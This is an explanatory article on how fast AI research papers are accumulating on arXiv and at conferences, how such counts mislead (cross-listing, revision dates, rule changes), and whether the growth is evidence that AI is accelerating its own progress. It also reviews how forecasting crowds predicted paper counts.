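# Growth in AI research output and whether it speeds up AI progress

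## What is being counted and what the feedback claim says

Most public research on artificial intelligence (AI) appears as papers, reports of perhaps ten pages in which researchers describe a method, an experiment or a proof. The number of these papers has grown for decades. In the 2020s AI systems began to help produce them, at first by polishing the prose and later by writing code, running experiments and drafting whole manuscripts. This raises the questions of how fast the literature is growing, how much of the growth comes from AI tools, and what the consequences are for AI progress. AI research is unusual in that the systems it creates can help with the next round of research. If better AI makes AI research faster, and faster research makes AI better, each advance might speed up the next. People often cite growth in the number of papers as evidence that this is happening, but whether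 it is good evidence depends on what the counts measure.

### Preprints, arXiv and the conferences

A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before peer review, in which other specialists judge it for a journal or conference. AI researchers post most of their preprints on arXiv (pronounced "archive"), a free online server. The physicist Paul Ginsparg founded it in 1991, and it became an independent non-profit organisation in July 2026. Volunteer moderators check that a submission belongs to the subject and meets basic scholarly standards, but they do not referee it, so a paper's presence on arXiv is little evidence that its results are correct.

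arXiv posts papers quickly. Under the timetable in its *Availability of submissions*, a paper submitted just before 14:00 US Eastern time on a Tuesday goes public at 20:00 that evening. The longest scheduled wait, over a weekend, is a little more than three days, though holidays and moderation can lengthen it. Each paper's identifier is based on the month it was announced, so a paper submitted late on Friday 31 July 2026 would carry an August number. Counting "July papers" by submission date will therefore give a different total from counting them by announcement date.

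Conferences work on a different timescale. In AI they carry much of the prestige that journals have in other sciences, and the best known are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Authors submit by a fixed deadline, reviewers score the papers, and the organisers accept a minority. For its 2026 meeting, NeurIPS set a full-paper deadline of 6 May and scheduled decisions for 24 September, 141 days later. Many reviewers are also authors, and ICML requires anyone with four or more submissions to review unless they file for an exemption.

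A conference submission is also a different unit from a publication. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*, a third-party tally, lists 19,809 submissions and 5,343 acceptances, or 27%. Reviewers rejected 8,452 papers, authors withdrew 5,096, and the organisers rejected 903 without review. Authors resubmit many unaccepted papers to later conferences, so adding up submissions across conferences counts some work twice.

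Authors wait nearly five months for a conference and a few hours for arXiv, so they have good reason to post on arXiv first. Posting establishes that they had the idea and lets other groups start using it. The conferences permit this even though they hide authors' names from reviewers. ICLR does not treat a related arXiv paper by the same authors as a breach of anonymity, and the NeurIPS template has an option that prints the authors' names and labels the document a preprint. ICLR's *A more open process*, a page about reviewing blog posts, describes release on arXiv before review as "an overwhelmingly common practice" in machine learning.

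Two exceptions affect the counts. Since October 2025, arXiv has required survey articles and position papers in computer science to pass peer review before they are posted (*Attention Authors*, 2025). A broader limit of two papers a month per submitter took effect on 1 October 2026, after arXiv had received 40,363 submissions across all fields in one month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes this limit as a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI tools. Because the limit applies only to the person who submits, the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns. Even so, if arXiv's totals flatten in 2027, the limit could be the cause, and researchers may be writing as much as before.

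### Growth rates and doubling times

The yearly growth rate, *g*, is this year's count divided by last year's, minus one. If a field produces 1,000 papers one year and 1,180 the next, *g* is 0.18, or 18%. The doubling time is how long the count takes to double if that rate holds. After *t* years of constant growth the count has multiplied by (1 + *g*)^*t*. Setting this equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

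doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*).

At 18% growth a year, the count doubles in about 4.2 years, and at 50% it doubles in about 1.7. Over ten years, 18% growth multiplies the count by about 5 and 50% growth multiplies it by about 58.

A quantity with a constant doubling time grows exponentially. Its proportional growth rate stays the same, although its curve gets steeper every year on an ordinary chart. Readers easily mistake this steepening for a rising growth rate. When the growth rate does rise, the doubling time shrinks, and forecasts that assume a fixed rate will be too low.

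### Output, productivity and capability

People discussing AI research often confuse three quantities. Research output is the number of papers or other countable products. Research productivity is the progress made per unit of research effort, where effort combines people, AI systems and computing power. AI capability is which tasks AI systems can complete and how reliably they do so.

A hypothetical example shows the difference between research output, progress and productivity. Suppose 1,000 researchers publish 1,000 papers a year. Fifty of the papers contain a method that developers adopt, and together those methods halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality. The researchers then start using an AI writing assistant and publish 2,000 papers the next year, but the additional thousand report minor variations on known results. Developers again adopt fifty new methods,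 and the computing power they need halves again. Output has doubled, but the rate of progress hasn't changed. Productivity has, if anything, fallen slightly, because the computing power used by the assistant now counts as part of the research effort.

The doubling could even do harm. A developer with time to read 200 papers, picked more or less at random, used to find ten useful ones and now finds five. Better search tools might make up for that, but they would have to improve just for the developer to keep finding ten.

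Output can also fall while productivity rises, as when a company stops publishing but finds twice as many useful methods. Capability can rise without a change in either. A developer that trains an existing design on ten times as many chips will usually get a better model, even if its researchers have found no new methods.

Some research deliberately uses output as a stand-in for progress. Tang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, defined the speed of innovation in AI as how soon a new preprint appears. This definition is practical because arXiv records each submission to the second, its records go back decades, and new ideas often appear as publications. But it assumes the point in dispute, that more output means faster progress. Under it, the writing assistant in the example doubles the pace of innovation. Tang and colleagues also counted the researchers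 entering the field, which matters because a larger workforce can produce more preprints without anyone working faster or better.

AI tools make paper counts an even weaker proxy for research. A paper once took enough labour that its existence was some evidence of research behind it. According to CERN Courier, arXiv now suspends authors whose manuscripts contain unmistakable signs of unchecked machine writing, such as references to nonexistent papers or a leftover note telling the author to fill in an experiment's real numbers. A manuscript with such a note adds to the count even though there is no experiment behind it.

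### The four links of the feedback claim

The feedback claim holds that better AI speeds up AI research, which in turn produces better AI. Where the argument starts from paper counts, it has four links:

1. AI tools produce more research.
2. More research contains more useful ideas.
3. Developers turn those ideas into better AI.
4. Better AI speeds up research again.

AI tools increase research output only if the researchers who use them finish more than they would have without them. Nobody can observe both cases for one person, so a test needs a comparison. Experimenters can give a tool to a random half of a group. Others can use publication records to compare people who adopted the tool with similar people who did not, though the adopters may have been more energetic to begin with. Total counts are weak evidence because they rise for several reasons at once. Boboris attributes part of arXiv's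 growth to AI tools and reports a sharp increase in submissions per author, which fits the idea that individuals are producing more. ICLR attributes much of the recent rise at machine-learning conferences to papers on which no author is qualified to review, which looks more like an influx of newcomers. Both could be happening, and telling them apart requires data on individuals, which ICLR says most conferences have not published.

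The step from more research to more useful ideas is harder to check, since no one keeps a register of useful ideas. Evidence for it would be growth in the number of ideas that other people take up. That number can grow even if the useful share of papers falls. In the invented field, if papers double to 2,000 and the useful share drops from 5% to 4%, the number of useful papers still rises from 50 to 80. The share would have to halve before the gain disappeared. Researchers can look at citations, reviewers' scores, and whether later systems use a method, but some of these measures grow with volume alone. Twice as many papers contain twice as many reference lists, so the average paper can receive as many citations as before even if readers have learned nothing more. A conference that accepts a steady fraction of submissions will also accept more papers when it receives more.

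Even when useful ideas exist, developers still have to find them, test them and build them into a model that performs better than the old methods would have on the same budget. Two kinds of evidence bear on this directly. Measurements of algorithmic progress show how far better methods reduce the computing power a model needs to reach the same performance. Ablations are experiments in which researchers remove a single method, train the model again and see how much performance drops. Rising scores on public tests are not enough, because developers also spend more on chips and data each year. Companies seldom disclose which published ideas went into a product, so it is hard to trace an idea from paper to model. There may also be a compute bottleneck, a limit on research speed set by the computing power available for experiments. If researchers already have more ideas than they can test, additional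 ideas would mostly add to the backlog.

The last link, which closes the loop, requires more than the first. A tool that made every researcher 20% faster would raise the pace of progress once, but would not keep raising it. Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a task or a research programme. For the loop to keep adding speed, each more capable generation of AI has to bring a larger uplift than the previous one. The uplift also has to come in the work that improves AI, so faster literature reviews in another field would not count. Experimenters can test this by repeating the same study with successive models. Companies can track their own research over several years, although they choose what to measure and what to release. Surveys can fill gaps where no measurement exists yet, but they record what experts believe, not measured uplift.

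The feedback loop can run without papers. An AI company can use its own systems to find better training methods, put those methods into its next model and publish nothing, so the feedback could be strong even if none of it appeared in the public literature. arXiv could also fill with machine-assisted papers that no developer ever uses. Paper counts are therefore mainly evidence about the first link, and evidence about the other three has to come from other sources.

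### Spreading ideas sooner and accelerating progress

The term "feedback" is used for two claims, one much stronger than the other. The weaker claim is that faster publication spreads ideas sooner, which seems plausible. Suppose a research group needs eight months to turn another group's idea into a finished paper. If it learns of the idea only after a 141-day conference review, each step from one idea to the next takes about 12.6 months. Posting the first group's paper on arXiv before review would cut the step to little more than eight months, so ideas would build on one another almost 1.6 times as fast.

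Removing the review delay brings a real gain, but only once. Before AI tools could write papers, AI researchers had already removed most of that delay by posting their work before review. The tools may also shorten the eight months themselves, but if writing up takes two of those months, even a perfect writing assistant can only cut the step to six. A suitable test of the weaker claim is to measure how long it takes others to use new work. Tang and colleagues included one such measure, the time from a preprint's release to its first citation.

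The stronger claim is that progress accelerates by itself. This requires all four links, or their private equivalents inside a company, to hold, and the gains must more than offset the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. For example, a developer with a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips might keep doubling the efficiency of its training methods, using its latest AI to help each time. Staff and chips are held fixed because a company that doubled both every year could improve faster without any feedback. If successive doublings take 12, 9 and 7 months, progress is accelerating by itself. If they take 12 months each, the AI's help only offsets the rising difficulty, and efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate. If they take 12, 16 and 21 months, the feedback exists but is too weak to keep progress from slowing. Growth models express the boundary between these cases as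 an equation.

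## How many AI papers appear each day

arXiv has no single subject called AI research. AI papers sit in at least six of its subject categories, and many of them sit in several at once, so anyone who wants a daily figure has to start from the server's total and narrow it down. People make different choices along the way, which is why published figures run from about 100 papers a day to more than 400.

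### All subjects together

Boboris gives arXiv's September totals for 2016, 2024 and 2026. A Polish radio report, RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*, gives the total for September 2025, and Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) gives the total for October 2026.

| Month | Submissions | Per day |
|---|---|---|
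| September 2016 | 9,869 | 329 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 686 |
| September 2025 | 26,646 | 888 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 1,345 |
| October 2026 | 42,152 | 1,360 |

From 2016 to 2024 the September total grew by 9.6% a year, fast enough to double in about seven and a half years. It then rose 30% in one year and 51% in the next. That is an average of 40% a year, which would double the total in just over two years.

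September 2026 was an unusually heavy month, though. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) reports 270,685 arXiv submissions from January to September 2026, 30% more than in the same months of 2025. That is an average of 992 a day. Without September in either year, growth was about 27%, roughly the previous year's pace.

arXiv's *Monthly Submissions* (2026) charts new submissions, so a revised version of an old paper does not count again. On 12 March 2026 the running total was 2,980,812, and a further 2,431 articles had migrated to arXiv from elsewhere. Together these make 2,983,243, exactly the number of articles then available on the site, so the series seems to exclude rejected manuscripts. If so, the newest monthly figures may later fall slightly, because moderators had probably not finished reviewing all the latest submissions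 when arXiv released the numbers.

### From all papers to AI papers

Authors give each arXiv paper one primary category and can cross-list it in others. Most AI research falls under six categories: cs.AI (artificial intelligence), cs.LG (machine learning), cs.CL (language), cs.CV (computer vision), cs.RO (robotics) and stat.ML (machine learning within statistics). A paper about a robot that learns from video might have cs.RO as its primary category and cross-listings in cs.CV, cs.LG and cs.AI. Adding up the six categories would count that paper four times, although arXiv's total includes it only once.

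The number of computer science papers on arXiv gives a rough upper limit on the number of AI papers there. arXiv's *Article statistics for 2025* lists 136,823 computer science papers that year, or 375 a day. Authors in other subjects cross-listed another 15,395, which raises the figure to 417 a day. The number of AI papers must be lower, since computer science also includes cryptography, databases, networks and many other fields. These totals exclude some stat.ML papers that have no computer science label, but probably too few to push the number of AI papers above the limit.

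The most useful count of AI papers comes from the company blog MoClaw, which gives 114,888 papers in 2025 for arXiv's cs.AI, cs.LG, cs.CL and cs.CV categories combined, or 315 a day. This total appears to count each paper once, even if it is listed in several of the four categories. MoClaw also gives 45,131 papers for cs.AI and 46,004 for cs.LG. These figures must include cross-listed papers, because otherwise two of arXiv's roughly forty computer-science categories would hold two-thirds of the subject's papers, which is hard to believe. If the total were simply the sum of the four category counts, language and vision would together have fewer than 24,000 papers, too few for two such busy fields.

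A company blog is a weak source, and this one lists four categories but elsewhere refers to three. Still, 315 papers a day is plausible, since it is below the upper limit of 417. Adding cs.RO and stat.ML would raise the figure somewhat, though many of those papers already carry one of the four labels. Excluding papers that have AI only as a secondary label would lower it, possibly by more. About 300 a day is a reasonable rough estimate for 2025.

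The same body of work can yield very different daily figures:

| What is counted | Papers a day |
|---|---|
| Four AI categories, 2018 | 48 |
| cs.AI alone, with cross-listings, 2025 | 124 |
| cs.LG alone, with cross-listings, 2025 | 126 |
| Four AI categories, 2025, per calendar day | 315 |
| Four AI categories, latest twelve months in MoClaw's count | 404 |
| All of computer science, with cross-listings, 2025 | 417 |
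| Four AI categories, 2025, per weekday | 440 |

The figure "more than 100 AI papers a day" may cover only one category, or it may be out of date. At the average growth rate in MoClaw's data, the four categories together passed 100 a day around 2021.

Figures above 400 papers a day often count only working days. arXiv announces new papers five days a week, so the year that averaged 315 papers per calendar day averaged 440 per weekday. The daily lists also vary considerably in length. Two from the week before Christmas 2025 had 556 and 412 papers in AI-related categories.

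In 2025, the four AI categories had 84% as many papers as computer science. Applying that ratio to the 12,840 computer-science papers of September 2025 gives an estimate of about 360 AI papers a day for that month. The estimate for September 2026 depends on which fields arXiv's growth over the year was in. If AI grew exactly as fast as arXiv as a whole, the estimate is about 545 a day. If all of the growth was in computer science and AI kept its 84% ratio, it is about 745.

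The lower figure is probably too low because cs.AI grew faster than the rest of the server, and the higher one is probably too high because physics also grew. The best single estimate for that month is 650 papers a day, give or take 100, counting each paper once and including those with AI as a secondary label.

### Conferences, indexes and earlier growth

Conference submissions have risen even faster than preprints. ICLR received about 11,600 submissions for its 2025 meeting and 19,809 for 2026, an increase of 71%. Between the two deadlines, in autumn 2024 and autumn 2025, arXiv's monthly total grew by 30%. NeurIPS submissions rose 38%, from 15,671 in 2024 to 21,575 in 2025. These figures cannot simply be added to the arXiv count, because many of the manuscripts are also on arXiv and a year's worth of conference submissions is counted on a single day.

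Wider counts include journals and conference proceedings from around the world. The best known is in Stanford University's annual AI Index report, which for several years used data from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The 2023 edition reported almost 500,000 AI publications worldwide for 2021, while the 2024 edition, also using CSET data, reported a little over 240,000 for 2022. The total fell because the two editions used different criteria for what counts as AI, and this change affected the total more than a decade of growth had.

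The AI Index's 2025 edition counts about 242,000 AI publications in 2023, or some 660 a day, up from about 102,000 in 2013. That is growth of 9% a year. arXiv's AI categories grew far faster over much of the same period, partly because researchers who had once published only in journals and proceedings began to post preprints too, which raised arXiv's count without increasing the total amount of research.

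Older studies of arXiv found growth as fast as, or faster than, most of the growth since. Tang and colleagues reported that AI preprints increased tenfold every six years, or 47% a year. Krenn and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, found that the monthly number of papers in cs.AI, cs.LG, stat.ML and the neural-computing category doubled about every 23 months, or 44% a year. In MoClaw's data, the number of papers grew by an average of 30.7% a year, from 17,635 in 2018 to 114,888 in 2025.

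The blog converts its 30.7% growth rate into a doubling time of 2.3 years using the "rule of 70", which divides 70 by the percentage growth rate. This rule is less accurate at high rates, and the exact formula gives 2.6 years.

These studies defined their categories differently, so they are only roughly comparable, but comparing them suggests that growth in AI preprints slowed in the early 2020s from a very high rate. Growth of 50% in 2026 would be a large acceleration for arXiv as a whole, but for AI it would be closer to a return to the pace of the 2010s, from a base many times larger.

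### Papers dated by their last revision

Counting papers by the wrong date can show a surge that didn't happen. arXiv's search page lets users search by the date of a paper's original submission or of its most recent revision, and the default is the most recent. In February 2026 Peter Woit of Columbia University used the default to count papers in hep-th, the category for theoretical high-energy physics, and reported in *Looks Like it is Happening…* that submissions had nearly doubled. After a reader pointed out the problem, he recounted by original submission date.

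| hep-th papers in December | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By most recent revision | 634 | 684 | 780 | 1,192 |
| By original submission | 800 | 811 | 815 | 855 |

December 2025 has 53% more papers than December 2024 when counted by last revision, but only 5% more when counted by original submission. Counting by last revision overstates growth because a paper moves to a later month when its authors upload a new version. Authors posted 800 papers in December 2022, for example, but the default search finds only 634 because many were later revised. Older months keep losing papers, while the newest months have had little time to lose any and also include older papers that authors revised recently.

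Fowlie (2026) showed that counting papers by their last revision date produces a spike in the latest month even when output isn't growing. He simulated five years in which authors post about 250 papers every month and revise each one about six months later, when a journal publishes it. By that count, a typical past month contains about 250 papers, all revised versions of earlier work. The final month contains about 250 revised papers plus about 250 new ones that haven't been revised yet, so it looks about twice as busy. If the simulation runs for another month, the spike moves to that month. Fowlie wrote the simulation after an AI-generated analysis mistook the spike in the real data for a trend and suggested that authors were using AI to revise their papers.

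In *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, the physicist Chang used an AI coding tool to check Woit's numbers and found that most of the doubling disappeared when the search used original dates. Chang also ran the comparison for cs.AI and, in a comment on Woit's blog, said the pile-up of recent revisions was clearer in cs.AI than in physics. The default search is therefore especially likely to show a false surge in AI papers.

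A real increase followed a few months later. In *HEP-TH and AI*, Woit counted papers by original date, excluded cross-listings, and found that hep-th submissions were about a third higher than in earlier years. Submissions in August 2026 were 49% higher than in August 2025. The corrected increase had been about 13% in January and early February.

Counts based on arXiv identifiers can be slightly off because identifiers follow the month of announcement, so a moderation backlog pushes papers into the next month's numbers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told 404 Media that some papers were waiting days or weeks (Gault, 2026).

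### Sixfold in two years, or 18% a year

In *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv*, the economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, who blogs as paulgp, found no acceleration in machine learning papers. Paper counts were rising long before AI tools arrived, so he compared growth rates before and after 2024. Growth rose from 14% to 19% a year in economics and from 9% to 14% in statistics. In machine learning, where he would have expected the biggest jump, it was 18% a year in both 2022–2024 and 2024–2026. He dated papers by original submission and warned readers about the error of dating them by revision, so that error cannot explain his result.

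The other claim comes from coverage of arXiv's October announcement. The Russian outlet The Insider and *AI 灌水稿激增* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, both report that submissions to cs.AI rose more than sixfold in two years, or about 145% a year. A count growing 18% a year would rise only 1.4-fold in the same time.

The sixfold rise can only belong to a smaller category such as cs.AI. Gault attributes it to all of computer science, which arXiv's totals rule out. If computer science had grown sixfold and stayed within the 40,363 submissions arXiv received in September 2026, it would have had at most 6,727 papers in September 2024. It had 12,840 a year later, an increase of at least 6,113, but arXiv's total for all subjects rose by only 6,077 that year. Physics, mathematics and every other subject together would have had to shrink, and would have had almost no submissions in September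 2026. The other sections must have grown by less than the doubling the Insider reports, because arXiv as a whole grew by a factor of 1.96 and cs.AI grew much faster.

Part of the gap arises because the two claims concern different categories, as Goldsmith-Pinkham's series covers machine learning, not cs.AI. By arXiv's definition, cs.AI covers the areas of AI that have no category of their own, such as planning and knowledge representation, while machine learning, language, vision and robotics have theirs. Its name also makes it the obvious choice for newcomers writing about chatbots or AI agents. In MoClaw's count, cs.AI grew 13-fold between 2018 and 2025, while the four categories together grew 6.5-fold, and its latest quarterly figure was 78% higher than a year earlier. Two years of growth at that rate would multiply the count by 3.2, about half the reported rise.

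Timing could explain much of the remaining difference. Goldsmith-Pinkham's second period covers only part of 2026 and averages over two years, whereas arXiv compared a record September with the September two years earlier. Growth across arXiv was about 27% for the first eight months of 2026 and 51% in September. A study that ended in the spring would have missed most of the surge, as would a count of hep-th papers.

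Authors may also have changed how they label their papers. If people who used to choose cs.LG as their primary category now choose cs.AI, the cs.AI series speeds up and the cs.LG series slows down, even if the amount of research doesn't change. This would help explain why machine learning showed no acceleration when economics and statistics did. Relabelling cannot explain the growth of the server's total, which does not depend on labels. A combined monthly count of all six categories, by original date and with each paper counted once, would show how much of the rise in cs.AI came from the other five.

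The difference between papers received and papers posted probably matters least. Goldsmith-Pinkham counted posted papers, while the sixfold figure may include manuscripts that moderators later rejected. But if cs.AI postings had grown by a factor of only 1.4 while submissions grew by six, moderators who accepted 95% of manuscripts in 2024 would be accepting about 22% in 2026. arXiv has complained of many unsuitable submissions, but it has reported nothing that suggests rejections on that scale.

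Both claims can be true, but neither gives the growth rate of AI research as a whole. The 18% figure covers one large, established category over a period mostly before the surge, and the sixfold rise is for the fastest-growing category in what was then arXiv's busiest month. The totals suggest that AI papers as a group grew about 30% a year up to 2025. In the year to September 2026, they grew between 50%, if AI grew only as fast as arXiv overall, and 100%, if all of arXiv's growth came from computer science.

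### How arXiv's rules have changed the count

arXiv changed its rules several times between October 2025 and October 2026. Each change tends to reduce the number of papers it posts, so the counts probably understate how fast authors were producing manuscripts.

At the end of October 2025, arXiv began requiring peer review for survey articles and position papers in computer science only. According to The Decoder, arXiv had never officially accepted these kinds of paper, but moderators had let them in at their discretion. Many of the surveys it was receiving were little more than annotated bibliographies, which AI tools can produce easily. Computer-science papers fell from 13,732 in October to 11,386 in November and 10,905 in December, though some decline was likely anyway because October had been the subject's busiest month of 2025. The rule removes some papers and only delays others, since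 a survey can still go up once a journal or conference accepts it. Because other subjects have no such rule, it lowers AI's apparent share of arXiv.

In November 2025 arXiv announced that every submission must include an English version. According to Physics Today, the announcement drew more than 45 opposing comments within several weeks, which arXiv's administrators called record pushback. The requirement should barely affect counts of AI papers, because AI researchers already write nearly all their papers in English.

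An academic email address used to be enough to qualify a new author to post on arXiv. Since 21 January 2026, Gault reports, new authors have needed an endorsement from someone already established there. A study that used arXiv to count people entering AI research would therefore find fewer after that date, even if just as many were trying.

arXiv announced its suspensions for unchecked AI output in May 2026, and they last a year. ETV Bharat (2026) describes the procedure: a moderator flags the paper, a section chair confirms the evidence, and the author can appeal. After the year is over, a suspended author can post only papers that a peer-reviewed journal or conference has already accepted. Since arXiv acts only on unmistakable evidence, the suspensions themselves probably remove few papers, although the threat may lead some authors to check their work or send it elsewhere. Submissions reached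 their September record four months after the announcement.

The monthly submission cap of October 2026 is the change most likely to slow the growth in daily papers. According to The Insider, rejected manuscripts count toward the month's cap because they also take moderators' time. Papers that the author withdraws before publication do not count, nor do manuscripts still in the queue from the previous month. Since 2024, authors have also been limited to three submissions under consideration at once.

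October set a new record despite the cap, with 4.4% more papers than September and the same number of weekdays. A rise at that time of year is normal. In 2025, for example, computer-science papers increased by 7% between September and October. The cap may therefore have slowed growth slightly, or it may have had no effect yet. Dietterich blames the large number of poor papers on a relatively small proportion of authors, and the cap affects only those who would have submitted more than two papers in a month. Those who cannot take turns submitting with co-authors can wait, so a researcher who finished four papers in October could post two that month and two in November.

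## Forecasts of paper counts and how they turned out

Since at least 2019, forecasting platforms have asked volunteers to predict how many AI papers will appear on arXiv. Each volunteer assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and the platform combines these into a crowd forecast. Its staff later record the true count. The results give some idea of informed people's ability to predict the growth of the literature, and of whether the 2026 surge was foreseeable.

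### All AI papers together

One of these platforms began as Foretell, a project of Georgetown's CSET. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) presented it as a way to give policymakers forecasts of measurable trends and link them to broader scenarios. Foretell later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has closed and left a public archive.

In June 2020 the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2020) asked how many AI papers would appear on arXiv from July to September. A paper qualified if it had any of five labels: artificial intelligence, computer vision, computation and language, machine learning, or robotics. Staff counted revised papers by their original submission date, which avoids the false surge that revision dates produce. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2021), the crowd's mean forecast was 10,793 and the actual count was 10,808, or about 117 papers a day.

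Luck probably explains much of why the error was only 15 papers. The 64 forecasters chose among five ranges, most of them 2,000 papers wide, so their mean depends on the value assumed for "more than 12,000". Their final forecast put 56% on the correct range, 25% above it and 20% below. The question stayed open until the end of September, when nearly all the papers were already public. Forecasters who had checked the running count would have been far more certain, so most probably extended the recent trend, which only had to hold for three months.

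The next question was harder because forecasters had to answer by 1 July 2021, the first day of the six months it covered. The crowd gave a 63% chance to more than 30,000 papers and a 1% chance to fewer than 26,000. The actual count was below 26,000. The exact count isn't in the archive, but the median forecast was above 30,000, so it was at least 15% too high.

The forecasters seem to have extended a trend that had just slowed. Doubling the 10,808 papers of summer 2020 gives a rough estimate of 21,600 for the second half of that year. From that base, the median forecast implies growth of around 40%, close to the 44% a year that Krenn and colleagues found in older data, while the actual count implies at most 20%.

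Forecasters did better on computer vision's share of AI papers in the second half of 2020. The share was between 33% and 36%, and forecasters in the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2020) had split most of their probability between that range and the one just below it. A share is easier to predict than a count because growth in the whole field largely cancels out. This question, too, stayed open until most of the period was over, which may have helped the forecasters.

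### Single topics on Metaculus

Metaculus is a forecasting website whose members draw a probability curve over a range of possible answers. Its first question about AI papers covered all of 2019 (Metaculus, 2019). The community's forecast was only 1% too high, but members could forecast until the end of October, when two months of the year were left.

The funder Open Philanthropy then commissioned a tournament with prize money. Several of its questions covered narrower topics, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and few-shot learning, in which a system learns a task from a few examples. Metaculus' *How many e-prints on AI Safety, interpretability or explainability will be published* (2021) grouped research on preventing harm from AI with research on understanding how models reach their answers.

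arXiv has a category for language research but none for these other topics. To count them, someone has to search its records for particular words and take the number of matches as the answer. That number depends on vocabulary as well as research. A search for "few-shot" finds a paper that mentions the term once in its abstract and misses a paper that studies the same problem as "in-context learning". If authors switch from one phrase to the other, the count falls even though the research continues.

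The table compares the forecasts with the results. All the forecasts are medians except the first, which is a mean.

| Question | Months left when forecasting closed | Forecast | Result | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative: all AI, July–September 2020 | 0 of 3 | 10,793 | 10,808 | 0% |
| Metaculus: all AI, 2019 | 2 of 12 | 27,360 | 27,050 | 1% |
| Metaculus: few-shot learning, six months to June 2021 | 4 of 6 | 749 | 744 | 1% |
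| Metaculus: reinforcement learning, six months to June 2021 | 4 of 6 | 1,748 | 1,590 | 10% |
| Metaculus: computation and language, six months to June 2021 | 4 of 6 | 4,391 | 3,938 | 12% |
| Metaculus: reinforcement learning, year to January 2022 | 10 of 12 | 4,031 | about 3,380 | 19% |
| Metaculus: language processing, year to January 2022 | 10 of 12 | 9,585 | 8,066 | 19% |
| Metaculus: few-shot learning, two years to February 2023 | about 22 of 24 | 4,410 | 4,090 | 8% |
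| Metaculus: AI safety and related topics, two years to February 2023 | 22 of 24 | 1,464 | 1,211 | 21% |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative: all AI, July–December 2021 | 6 of 6 | over 30,000 | under 26,000 | at least 15% |

Forecasts were most accurate when made near the end of the period they covered. Few-shot learning is the exception, perhaps because it was a young topic that kept growing while larger ones slowed. All seven topic forecasts were too high, but the errors are not independent. The forecast periods overlap, so a single slowdown in 2021 could have caused most of them.

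The crowds judged their own uncertainty better than their medians suggest. If a crowd is well calibrated, about half of all results should fall between its lower and upper quartiles. Of the six topic questions with published quartiles, four had results in that range, and the computation and language count missed it by five papers. The one clear failure was the one-year question on reinforcement learning, where the result was more than 400 papers below the lower quartile.

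*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), a wider analysis, covered the 69 of 111 tournament questions that had resolved by June 2023. It also found that forecasters had overestimated the number of publications, but that they had underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do. This difference is a modest reason not to use paper counts to measure AI capability. Prieto warns that counts over six months may follow the conference calendar more than underlying growth, and most of the questions resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT.

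### Forecasts at the top of the permitted range

Each Metaculus question has a range of answers set in advance. Forecasters can put probability above the top of the range, but the site records it as a single probability, so "more than 50,000" covers both 51,000 and 500,000. Two of the long-term questions on paper counts reached the top of their ranges.

The first question covers the number of reinforcement learning papers from December 2020 to the end of 2030, with a ceiling of 50,000. In autumn 2024, the Metaculus median was 49,790. When forecasting closed in February 2025, Metaculus (2020) showed 54.5% of the probability above the ceiling but still displayed the forecast as "50k", which a reader could easily mistake for a precise estimate. A later copy of the page correctly lists it as more than 50,000. The other question covers few-shot learning papers from 2020 to the end of 2026, with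 a ceiling of 20,000. In autumn 2024, Metaculus had 47.2% of the probability above the ceiling. The final Metaculus (2020) estimate was above it, as in the first question.

A median above the ceiling shows only that the crowd thought the count was more likely than not to exceed the ceiling, so there is no central estimate to compare with the result. The lower quartile is still informative. For reinforcement learning, the crowd put a 25% chance on fewer than about 38,500 papers.

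A similar question with a ceiling of 100,000 suggests that the 50,000 ceiling distorted the forecast of 49,790. Its Metaculus median for reinforcement learning papers from January 2021 to the end of 2026 was 34,770. Medians do not subtract exactly, but the difference between the two forecasts leaves only about 15,000 papers for 2027 to 2030, or 3,750 a year, barely more than the field produced in 2021. Reaching 34,770 papers by the end of 2026 requires growth of about 21% a year from the 2021 count, and four more years at that rate would bring the total to about 94,000. Forecasters may have taken the 50,000 ceiling as a hint about plausible answers, or they may not have updated forecasts they made years earlier.

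The ceiling had little effect on forecasts of language-processing papers, because that question allows answers up to 350,000. Metaculus (2021) gives a median of 109,600 papers for the nine years to January 2030, with quartiles of 85,820 and 147,000. Its latest estimate is 110,000. Since the first year produced 8,066 papers, the median implies growth of 10% a year. If language research grew at 30%, roughly the average for the main AI categories up to 2025, the total would be about 258,000. The forecast may therefore prove far too low, although the forecasters overestimated the number of language papers in 2021.

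Two other questions, on AI safety and few-shot learning, are due to resolve at the end of 2026. For papers on AI safety and related topics from 2021 through 2026, the latest Metaculus estimate is 7,121, and an earlier Metaculus forecast had quartiles of 4,657 and 10,220. The first two years or so produced 1,211 papers. If both questions use the same search terms, reaching 7,121 would take growth of about a third each year after that. Few-shot learning would need growth of only around 20% a year to reach its ceiling of 20,000 papers, assuming about 1,200 in 2020 in addition to the 4,090 counted in the two years to February 2023. If few-shot learning kept pace with AI research as a whole, it probably passed that ceiling.

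### The share of papers that involve AI in other sciences

The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. Its second survey, in 2025, covered scientific discovery. The experts predicted that "AI-engaged" papers in physics, materials science and medicine would rise from 3% of the total in 2022 to about 30% in 2030. Members of the public predicted about two-thirds as much.

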